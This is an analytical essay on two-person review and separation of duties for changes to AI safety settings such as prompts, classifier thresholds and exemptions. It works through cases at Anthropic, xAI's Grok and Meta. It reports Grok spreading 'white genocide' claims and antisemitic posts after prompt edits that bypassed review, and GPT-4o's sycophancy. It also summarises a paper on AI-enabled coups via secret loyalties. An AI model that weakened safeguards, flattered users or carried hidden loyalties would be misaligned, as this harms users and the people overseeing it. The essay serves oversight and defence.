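# Separation of duties and two-person review for changes to AI safety configuration

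## What AI safety configuration is and how a change takes effect

Safety configuration consists of the settings outside an AI model's weights that change what the deployed system refuses, blocks, flags or allows. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces, and they determine what the model can do. In an assistant offered to the public, the settings include standing written instructions, filters, on-off switches and lists of customers with special permissions. Staff can change many of these in minutes without retraining the model.

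Who may change an AI system's safety settings, and who has to agree first, matters for safety. Banks and software companies have long used two controls for similarly sensitive changes. Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone. Two-person review requires someone other than the author to examine and approve a change before it takes effect. How well either control works on an AI system depends partly on what the settings are and how an edit reaches users.

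### Settings, weights and program code

Anthropic offers one set of weights as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ in configuration. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, they are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos, which has looser filters for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

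The third element is program code, the software that receives a request, sends it to a filter, compares the filter's score with a cut-off and passes the reply back. The cut-off is a number that the code looks up, so raising it from 0.50 to 0.70 lets more through without changing the weights or the program.

| Setting | What it controls | An edit that loosens protection |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message | Deleting the line that tells the model to decline a topic |
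| Safety classifier | A separate model that scores inputs or outputs for harm | Switching it off, or replacing it with a weaker one |
| Threshold | The classifier score at which the system blocks or flags | Raising the number |
| Moderation rules | The written account of what counts as harmful and what happens to a request that matches | Moving a category from "block" to "allow" |
| Feature flag | A switch that turns a function on or off for some or all users without a new software release | Turning a filter off for one group of accounts |
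| Exemption | Permission for a vetted customer to work under weaker filters | Adding a customer to the list |

Retraining a safety classifier is a borderline case. It changes the classifier's weights but not the assistant's, so it counts as a change to safety configuration.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user pastes in a few hundred lines of code and asks an assistant to find the security holes. Companies arrange the steps that follow differently, but the published accounts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share most of them.

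The service first looks up the account, because feature flags and exemptions depend on it. With Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic stopped new developer accounts from editing Claude's earlier turns while keeping the transcript of its thinking, a method outsiders had used to copy the model's abilities. Existing accounts kept the old behavior. Two developers calling the same model on the same day could therefore be subject to different rules, depending on when each signed up.

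Next the service assembles the system prompt. In a large product, one person rarely writes all of it. In *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, a February 2026 episode of Google's podcast for reliability engineers, Barnes, a product manager on the company's model safety staff, said that several people may each contribute parts of the instructions and that the model sometimes receives contradictory ones. He wanted engineers to be able to view everything that reaches the model. That visibility matters for review too, because a colleague who approves one edited paragraph may never look at the whole prompt. A system prompt also cannot guarantee how the model behaves because, as Barnes noted, models do not follow every instruction.

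An input classifier then scores the request, and the service compares the score with a threshold. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists memory, files, connected services and web search results among the things its classifiers examine, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

If the request passes, the model starts to write, and an output classifier scores the reply. Anthropic has partly merged these two checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that scores the reply in batches as the model produces it, together with the prompt, because a reply that looks harmless alone can look harmful beside its prompt. Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so a classifier that needs less compute runs first. In one version, this first classifier screened all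 traffic and passed about 10% of it to the large one, and only the large one could refuse.

The two thresholds in that design serve different purposes. The researchers set the first to flag the vast majority of their collected attacks, and the second to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. An engineer who raised the first threshold would, on paper, save money by sending less traffic to the expensive second-stage classifier, but that classifier would never examine the traffic below the new threshold.

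The moderation rules define what the classifiers should detect. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use (useful to attackers and defenders alike), low-risk dual use and benign. The request from the user with the pasted code could fall into either dual-use category. Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find counted as low-risk, which the system mostly allowed but still often blocked as a precaution. Finding vulnerabilities that no other available model could find counted as high-risk, which the classifiers were meant to block. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed searches for vulnerabilities but still redirected requests to build exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.

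The response to a flagged request is also a setting. On Fable, a flagged request normally goes to a less capable Claude model, and the user is notified. For one category, requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic at first applied its safeguard invisibly. It reversed this soon after launch and called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may hold back its reply to a suspicious user while it runs extra checks. If a check fails, the user sees no text.

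More than one company can run safety filters on the same model. When customers use Claude through Google's cloud, Google also applies a filter for images of child sexual abuse, which Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes as separate from Anthropic's own filters. An approval rule inside Anthropic would not cover changes to Google's filter.

A user who works for a security firm may be covered by an exemption. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described manually vetted users whose output the company's real-time classifiers did not restrict. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers of access with reduced blocking, and the company kept the right to narrow or withdraw any access it granted. An exemption may lift only some restrictions. Defenders approved by OpenAI get fewer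 refusals from its classifiers for tasks such as malware analysis, but other safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on third parties.

After Anthropic approves a change, the customer sometimes has to activate it. On the developer platform, Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* instructs the customer's administrator to attach the grant to a workspace, a subdivision of the account, and make sure it is "Active". So a single administrator outside Anthropic can take the final step in weakening a filter.

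### How an edit reaches users

Software teams use four terms to describe moving a change into service. A commit is a saved change to a set of files, stored with its author's name and the time. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into the shared version, and is usually where colleagues comment and approve. Deployment puts a version onto the machines that serve users, sometimes for a small share of traffic first (a canary release). A rollback returns those machines to an earlier version. A setting can also be stored in a web console, as the workspace grants are, where a single click may replace the commit, pull request and deployment.

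OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which it says it did late on Sunday night (quoted in Willison, 2025). It began a full rollback to the earlier model on Monday.

Google's podcast gives the fullest account of these speeds. In it, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, a technical lead on the safety team for Google's Gemini models, said that even a small patch of extra training on a finished model takes weeks, mostly because people have to design the steps and build the data sets. Releasing the new model then takes several hours or days. Methods that train only narrow slices of the model take a couple of hours to train and another couple to deploy, but Ferreira withheld the details as proprietary. Engineers can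 block a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) within minutes by matching its exact wording, though a reworded version will get through.

Barnes put system instructions and filters among the faster things to change. Instructions can change at any time with little effort, and filters can change "more or less on the fly". He included filters that consist of a general-purpose language model and a written question about whether some content breaks a rule, which someone can change by editing a paragraph. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a similar remark from an outside programmer, that a new system prompt can quickly alter a chatbot's behavior without a full update.

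Anthropic appears to take longer. Its 2025 safeguards report says that adjusting a classifier to close a hole can often take 1 to 10 days, and that a new kind of defense takes weeks to months. Two changes in 2026 took about that long or longer. On June 12 the US government restricted Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by June 30 the company had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding work more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that loosening an overly broad biology filter took several weeks. The company redrafted the classifier's written rules, consulted internal and outside experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on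 harmful material.

The two companies' accounts are compatible. Anthropic was mostly describing retraining a classifier, which takes time because of the data and testing involved. Barnes was describing edits to an existing instruction or filter. Changing a threshold requires no new data, and it is technically possible to do it without testing first.

A change can also reach some platforms before others. The revised biology classifier went live on Anthropic's own apps and developer platform on August 6, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds were to follow. In the meantime, the same question could be checked by the old classifier or the new one, depending on where the user asked it.

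### An illustrative example: raising one threshold

The following figures are invented. A service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are harmful. With the threshold at 0.50, the safety classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. A product team proposes raising the threshold to 0.70, which would lower the catch rate to 85% and the false alarm rate to 0.3%.

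| Requests per day | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 9,500 | 8,500 |
| Harmful, missed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless, wrongly blocked | 99,900 | 29,970 |
| All blocked requests | 109,400 | 38,470 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 8.7% | 22.1% |

The team has a real case. At 0.50, more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one. The change spares 69,930 harmless requests a day, roughly 70 for each additional harmful request that gets through. False alarms can also be absurd. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that when Fable 5 came out, its writer asked "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a weaker model. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at launch, knowing that this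 would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought the misuse of such a capable model in biology could be catastrophic.

The other side of the ledger is a tripling of misses, from 500 to 1,500. Whether that is a bad trade depends on what the misses are. If most of the harmful requests are for crude jokes, 1,000 more a day may be tolerable. If they concern weapons, probably not. It also helps to look at the change from the position of one persistent attacker. The chance that a given harmful request gets through rises from 5% to 15%, so somebody who keeps rewording the same request needs about 7 attempts on average where 20 were necessary before. (This treats the attempts as independent. Real attackers learn from each failure, so both numbers are probably too high.)

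The product team also gets lopsided evidence, because people complain about wrongful blocks but rarely report the harmful answers they obtain. The 1,000 extra misses may therefore not appear on any dashboard.

Barnes recommends watching how often a filter fires, since a sudden jump probably means that something has changed. Such an alarm would detect this edit, which would cut the share of traffic that the service blocks from about 1.1% to 0.4%. But the rate can also fall because the classifier has improved. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest classifiers on live traffic without letting them block anything, the system flagged 0.05% of it, against the 0.38% that an earlier paper had reported for the previous generation. The new system was also the hardest to break of all those they tested. A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and misses, whereas moving the threshold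 on an existing one to reduce false alarms increases misses. The firing rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone has to run the classifier at its new setting on requests already known to be harmful and count how many it lets through.

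## Why configuration changes get less review than new models

Whether anyone runs that count depends on how a company classifies the edit. Before releasing a new model, the large developers test it for dangerous abilities, write up the results and have senior staff approve the launch. A raised threshold may skip all of this. The argument that such edits get too little scrutiny has four premises:

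1. An edit to the settings can change the safety of a deployed system as much as further training can.
2. Companies start a formal review when certain events occur, chiefly the arrival of a new or more capable model, and an edit to a setting is rarely one of those events.
3. Settings are cheap to change and to change back, so staff treat the edits as minor.
4. Product and operations teams own the settings, while the people who review releases work elsewhere.

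Public documents support these premises unevenly.

### How much a setting can change

Settings can matter as much as training, since they are all that separates Fable 5.1 from the restricted Mythos 5.1. In July 2025, xAI also used a setting to correct its chatbot Grok 4, which had been answering some questions by looking up what the company or its founder, Elon Musk, had said and siding with them. xAI said it had "tweaked the prompts", as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, and posted the details publicly on GitHub.

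Loosening a filter cannot give a model abilities it lacks, though. Even with every filter switched off, most models will still refuse some harmful requests because of their training. Loosening filters may hardly matter on a weak model, but it may matter enormously on one that could help somebody build a biological weapon, so the premise becomes more plausible as models improve.

The usual safety tests are poorly suited to catching such an edit. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test for dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise has staff judge what a model could contribute to a disaster "without appropriate mitigations". This is a sensible way to measure capability, but the results are the same before and after someone loosens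 a filter, because the testers left the filter out. Staff need a separate test of the safeguards to detect the change.

### What triggers a reassessment

Each company has published its own list of events that call for a new assessment. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, relies on Risk Reports, which are periodic public accounts of how dangerous the company's models are and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI uses a Safeguards Report. Google uses a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

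| Company | Events that call for a new assessment | Commitment when safeguards change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed; some powerful internal models; otherwise a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Keep to the safeguards it has described, or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later Risk Report |
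| OpenAI | New frontier models; agents that substantially advance capability; updates with unexpectedly large gains | Reassess if a significant change in deployment conditions makes the existing report inapplicable; review safeguards that seem not to work |
| Google | First outside release of a new frontier model; later versions whose new capabilities could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Submit material updates to a safety case to a governance body |

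Suppose the team that wants to raise a threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 is editing a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. Anthropic would not require a new analysis beforehand, because the edit does not make the model more capable. Staff should report the change if they consider it noteworthy, though perhaps months later. OpenAI could count the edit as a significant change in deployment conditions, but its examples are enabling fine-tuning (further training on an existing model), releasing the weights and adding significant features. Raising a filter's threshold seems unlike any of these. At Google, the edit would go to the governance body if it materially altered the safety case.

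All three companies count changed safeguards in some way, so new models are not the only trigger for review. The weakness is that someone must first decide that an edit is significant, and the person who knows most about the edit is usually the one making it. OpenAI assigns unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, but the group can rule only on cases that reach it.

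Anthropic's policy also commits the company to keeping its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the original ones, so an edit that took the system below that level would breach the policy no matter who approved it. Its promise about changes in general is looser. Anthropic says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk, but it expressly contrasts these with temporary changes, and settings are the easiest safeguards to change temporarily. Outsiders would also have trouble checking compliance because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's reporting still depends largely on its own account of itself.

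The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer OpenAI document written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, shows how a focus on capability can lead a company to overlook safeguards. It commits OpenAI to deciding every six months whether the published report on its most capable models needs an update, and it treats an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Loosening a filter does not change capabilities, so it would not prompt an update under this test. OpenAI must also update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. A sufficiently bad edit should meet that condition, but this again depends on someone noticing the edit.

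xAI has said less about timing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found commitments on when or how often to run evaluations in nine of them, and xAI's was not among the nine. The company has since issued xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which covers risks from the development, deployment and release of its models. All twelve policies in the comparison included safeguards for deployed models, and eleven included security for weights. None of the nine elements that the comparison tracked concerned who may alter a safeguard after launch.

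### Whether staff treat edits as minor

Some evidence goes against the premise that configuration changes get less review. Loosening Anthropic's biology filter, for example, took several weeks of work. Changes to prompts seem to have received less review. Anthropic first promised a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, in April 2026, which suggests that it had released some earlier changes after narrower tests.

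The claim about ownership also fits prompts better than filters. Anthropic describes choosing Claude Code's default settings as a decision for "the product layer", but at Google, Barnes is on the model safety staff, so safety specialists handle at least some edits to filters. It is harder to tell whether they need anyone else's agreement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its policy, approves "relevant" decisions about deployment, but it is unclear whether a new threshold counts as one.

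### Two people for the weights

Companies publish much firmer rules about weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to them must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also adds protections to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, including extra reviews for some changes, designated owners for critical files and a cryptographic signature on each commit. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights. Google recommends safeguards against one person accessing weights alone once a model has substantially accelerated AI development.

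In the same 2025 document, Anthropic describes testing updated classifiers before deployment and vetting customers before exempting them from some filters, but does not mention a second employee's approval for either step. This omission is weak evidence of its internal practice, since the company may require approvals it has not published. The repositories for "security infrastructure" might even include the files that store thresholds. Still, outsiders can verify that Anthropic has committed to a two-person rule for opening the weights, but not for switching off a filter.

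Companies have a sound reason to guard weights more closely than configuration. Anthropic explains that people could use stolen weights to run its models without the deployment protections. A thief could run the model on private machines indefinitely, and the company could not take it back. After a filter edit, the model is still on the company's own servers, where staff can undo the change.

The same reasoning shows how much the filters matter, since much of the harm from theft comes from the thief escaping them. An employee who quietly exempts one account from a filter causes a small version of that harm without touching the weights. The two-person rule would not stop this, because it controls only access to the weights.

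### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code got worse for some users while the underlying models stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Users had complained of delays so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible so that people could change it, but most kept the default. The company restored the old default on April 7.

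The March 26 change was supposed to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, by deleting the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen to do what it was doing, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

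The April 16 change most resembles an edit to safety configuration. A new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested the line for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations they ran. After complaints, they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

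A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a prompt edit lowers a model's success rate on programming tasks from 80% to 77%. Testers would need roughly 1,500 tasks under each version of the prompt for the gap to reach twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real effect from chance. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number. A test with a few hundred tasks could easily show no difference. Adding tasks will not help if none of them exercise the ability that the edit damaged.

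Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

Anthropic then tightened its controls. It will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might reduce intelligence will go through a waiting period, more tests and a gradual rollout. More employees will use the exact public version, and Anthropic will improve the AI tool that reviews its code. Most of these measures are tests, and Anthropic did not say that a second person must approve each prompt change.

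Users got worse code and some ran through their usage limits faster, but Anthropic reported no dangerous output, and none of the changes concerned a safety filter. The bug was in program code, and ordinary code review missed it. An instruction about length unintentionally lowered coding ability, and weeks of testing did not reveal the problem. By analogy, an instruction about tone or brevity might weaken refusals, though one postmortem is not enough to establish how often that happens.

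### Is lighter review justified?

A bad setting can stay in place for weeks even though staff can undo it in minutes, which weakens the argument that checking it beforehand wastes time. The Claude Code changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Much of the 34 days was spent deciding what to do, and much of the 15 days was spent finding the cause. In the invented threshold example, the edit let through 1,000 more harmful requests a day, which would add up to 4,000 in 4 days and 34,000 in 34 days. Restoring the old threshold would not undo the answers already given. A bad safety edit could also last longer than the Claude Code changes, because Claude Code's users complained loudly and people who receive harmful answers rarely do. Reversibility is a better argument for less review when an edit's damage is mild and visible, such as when a stricter filter annoys legitimate users.

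Quick changes can also protect people. When GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI first edited the prompt, then carried out a slower rollback. Anthropic also wanted to be able to reinforce safety constraints through the prompt when a jailbreak patch wasn't ready, according to October 2024 plans still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Delaying such edits until a committee met would do harm. But both companies wanted quick edits to make a system safer, which is no reason to rush edits that loosen its safeguards. A company could let one person tighten a filter immediately but require a second person's approval to relax it.

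That rule works well for thresholds, where a higher number plainly lets more through, but less well for prompts, because nobody can predict all of a prompt's effects from its wording. The length limit, for example, looked harmless. An urgent prompt edit therefore still needs tests soon afterward, even if its author meant it as a precaution. A second opinion can also be quick. Anthropic's rule for weights already relies on a colleague who responds at the time of the request.

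The GPT-4o episode also supports the objection that companies review model releases badly too. A model update caused the flattery, which OpenAI later acknowledged it had missed. Reviewing every settings edit like a model update would not guarantee that problems are caught.

Some updates to a model's weights can fall outside a safety framework, just as a prompt edit can. OpenAI had updated its Preparedness Framework only ten days before the GPT-4o update. The framework concerns severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. A model that becomes more flattering has not obviously gained any capability, so the framework might not cover its update. Better capability tests would not catch the problem in either kind of change. Testers would have to examine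 the product as users receive it, with its current prompt and filters, and test it again whenever any of those parts changes.

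## Unauthorized, authorized and legitimate changes

Testing can show what an edit does to the product, but not whether anyone should have made it. That depends on three properties, which people often run together when they call a change "unauthorized":

- **Access:** the editor's account had the technical permission to make the change.
- **Authorization:** the people named in the organization's own procedure agreed to this particular edit before it took effect.
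- **Legitimacy:** the edit served purposes that the organization could defend openly.

Every edit that reaches users passes the access test, at least in the sense that some account could make it, even if a thief used that account with a stolen password. An edit can have one of the other two properties without the other, as these invented cases show.

| | Purpose the company could defend | Purpose it could not defend |
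|---|---|---|
| Approved | Two employees agree, after tests, to relax a filter that keeps blocking biology homework | A chief executive wants a friend's account exempted from a filter, and the reviewer signs |
| Not approved | An engineer tightens a filter at 3 a.m. during an attack and asks nobody | An employee takes a bribe to exempt an account |

Requiring a colleague to approve every edit before it takes effect would stop a bribed employee from making an unauthorized change. It would also slow down an engineer making a legitimate change at 3 a.m., and it would not stop an improper change involving a friend of the chief executive, because that change would already have approval.

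A company can defend a purpose openly without publishing every detail, since a list of the exact phrases that trigger a block would mostly help attackers. The public doesn't have to like the purpose either. But the company's willingness to defend an edit isn't enough to make it legitimate, because a shameless owner could defend anything. A stricter version of the test requires the reasons to be consistent with the law and the company's own published commitments.

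### Grok from February to July 2025

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced the discovery to screenshots that one user posted on X. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the edit. He said that Musk had no part in it and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out.

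Accounts of how the line got there differ. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Babuschkin as saying that an employee pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the change reportedly slipped through a review before a larger update went live. Both could be true if the employee asked nobody and the people checking the larger update then overlooked the added line. xAI needed a technical lock if the employee could skip review. But if reviewers were shown the line and missed it, a lock would not have prevented this, and xAI needed a review that showed each prompt edit separately.

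The edit fails the legitimacy test on xAI's own account, since Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values". He also argued that the system was working as it should, because users could see the prompt and complain. He has a point, because outsiders found the line and the company removed it within days. But the prompt also told Grok never to display its instructions, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep them from appearing in replies by accident. Whatever the reason, xAI had partly tried to block the access that users relied on to check the prompt.

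By April, Grok's answers about who spread the most misinformation on X had changed again. It had previously named Trump and Musk, but The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now replied that the largest source was hard to identify. The outlet took this consistency as a sign of deliberate modification. The new answer is arguably more careful. From the answers alone, an outsider can't tell whether xAI had corrected an overconfident claim or had used an approved process to do what the February edit attempted without approval.

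At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO's streaming service. xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI also said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

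Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the remedies that xAI promised:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

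xAI named nobody and did not explain how the editor had avoided the review. Without that, outsiders can't judge whether the new checks fit the hole. An engineer who can approve his own edits calls for a different fix from one who can write straight to the live system.

On Monday, July 7, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. The promise to publish seemed to be working, since people outside the company could read the new text. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as Grok could substantiate them. By the next day, Grok was producing antisemitic posts and calling itself "MechaHitler".

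xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the X bot rather than the published edit. According to its explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. It stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Staff looked for the cause through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions, and they identified three passages. According to the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, one described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, when a thread already contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same vein instead of declining.

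xAI did not call the July update unauthorized, and staff may well have approved it. But a colleague who approves a code update has not necessarily approved every instruction that the update switches on, and may never have seen the text. Old instructions are a particular hazard here, because somebody may have approved them once, for an earlier version of the product. The July case therefore doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table. The update may have had approval while the words that did the damage had none that was current.

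### Did xAI keep its promises?

For a while, xAI partly kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found in November 2025 that the company was regularly releasing prompts for several versions of Grok. But Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history did not include the sentence about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July posts. Staff were updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged xAI to make each new prompt appear there automatically when it went live.

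In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompt repository was last updated on November 18, 2025, although the company had updated three of its other repositories as recently as September 10. xAI probably stopped publishing changes to Grok's prompts, though the prompts may have stayed the same for almost ten months.

No public evidence shows whether xAI added the promised checks on employees. The July failure doesn't show that xAI failed to add them, because it came from a code update rather than an edit to the prompt. But it suggests that the promise was too narrow, since a rule that covers only the prompt file leaves out any other code that can feed text to the model.

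xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. The sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at about 3 p.m. the next day, so if "morning" meant Pacific time, xAI took at least three hours to disable the bot after noticing the problem. It had not said when its planned monitoring team would be ready, so the delay may have happened because the team didn't exist yet. Round-the-clock monitoring also does little good unless the people on duty have permission to turn the system off.

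### Meta's rule change of January 2025

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its moderation rules without anyone bypassing its controls. On January 7, 2025, the company announced that it was cutting back fact-checking and loosening its rules on contentious subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the changes himself. They concerned what people may post rather than what a chatbot may answer, but both kinds of rules are moderation rules, and Meta also reduced its use of automated detection for some violations.

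The criticism came from the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions. In April, the Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not told the public what human rights checks, if any, it had carried out beforehand. The Board objected to the steps Meta's leaders had left out, but did not dispute that they could change the rules.

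"Authorized" can mean either that the chief executive agreed to a change or that the company followed its usual process for changing a rule. Here, only the first was true. The usual process is partly meant to uncover things a chief executive is unlikely to know. For example, the Board wanted Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would have worse effects in countries in armed conflict.

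Meta's purpose was at least open to public argument. In January, the Oversight Board had welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking, and it noted in an update that Meta had announced wider changes, which it would review. Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* called that first response an "ill-considered quasi-endorsement" and argued that the Board should have analyzed all the changes before welcoming any of them. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the new rules were better. The case for following the usual procedure holds either way, because even a good rule can have effects that nobody checked.

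### When the requester can dismiss the reviewer

Two-person review assumes that the second person can refuse. An owner or chief executive who wants a filter turned off can ask the reviewer to approve the edit and replace a reviewer who won't. Nobody has to steal a password or evade a check, so the record will show that two people were involved and the procedure was followed.

Several accounts of xAI describe something like this, though they come from insiders and former staff and are hard to check. In early 2026 Grok caused an international scandal by producing sexualized images of real people, including children. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the company had embraced sexualized material and ignored internal warnings. According to The Independent's summary of their investigation, insiders alleged that the push came from Musk himself.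 A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration* said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. If these accounts are right, Musk, the most powerful person in the company, approved the loosening, and a rule against unreviewed edits would not have caught it.

The powerful requester is not always the owner. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it fired him for pressing for safeguards on Grok. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's account that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those directives and dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. xAI did not immediately respond to requests for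 comment, and no court has ruled on the claims. Kim's account of Musk is hard to reconcile with that of the other former staff, but in both, someone who objected faced a superior who could ignore or remove him.

Babuschkin said that the employee behind the February edit "thought it would help" and that Musk was not involved. If so, the employee shielded the owner from criticism without being asked. A reviewer who made the same guess about the owner's wishes might have let the edit through.

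*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove a check on seizing power. In the past, people trying to seize power needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. AI could do those people's work. The paper describes three ways this might happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that passes security tests and takes effect later. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities in areas such as cyberattack, weapons development and persuasion. The proposed defenses include rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest systems among several parties.

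Safety configuration is most directly relevant to exclusive access. If an executive can exempt one account from the filters and no reviewer dares to object, whoever holds that account has abilities that everyone else lacks. Safety configuration is less closely connected to secret loyalty. A line in a prompt that protects the owner is a crude kind of loyalty, and users found it within days, but controls on settings might all miss a loyalty trained into the weights. The argument about coups also assumes AI capable enough to replace much of an army or a government. It gives a reason to make reviewers independent early, but the Grok incidents are not evidence that a coup is near.

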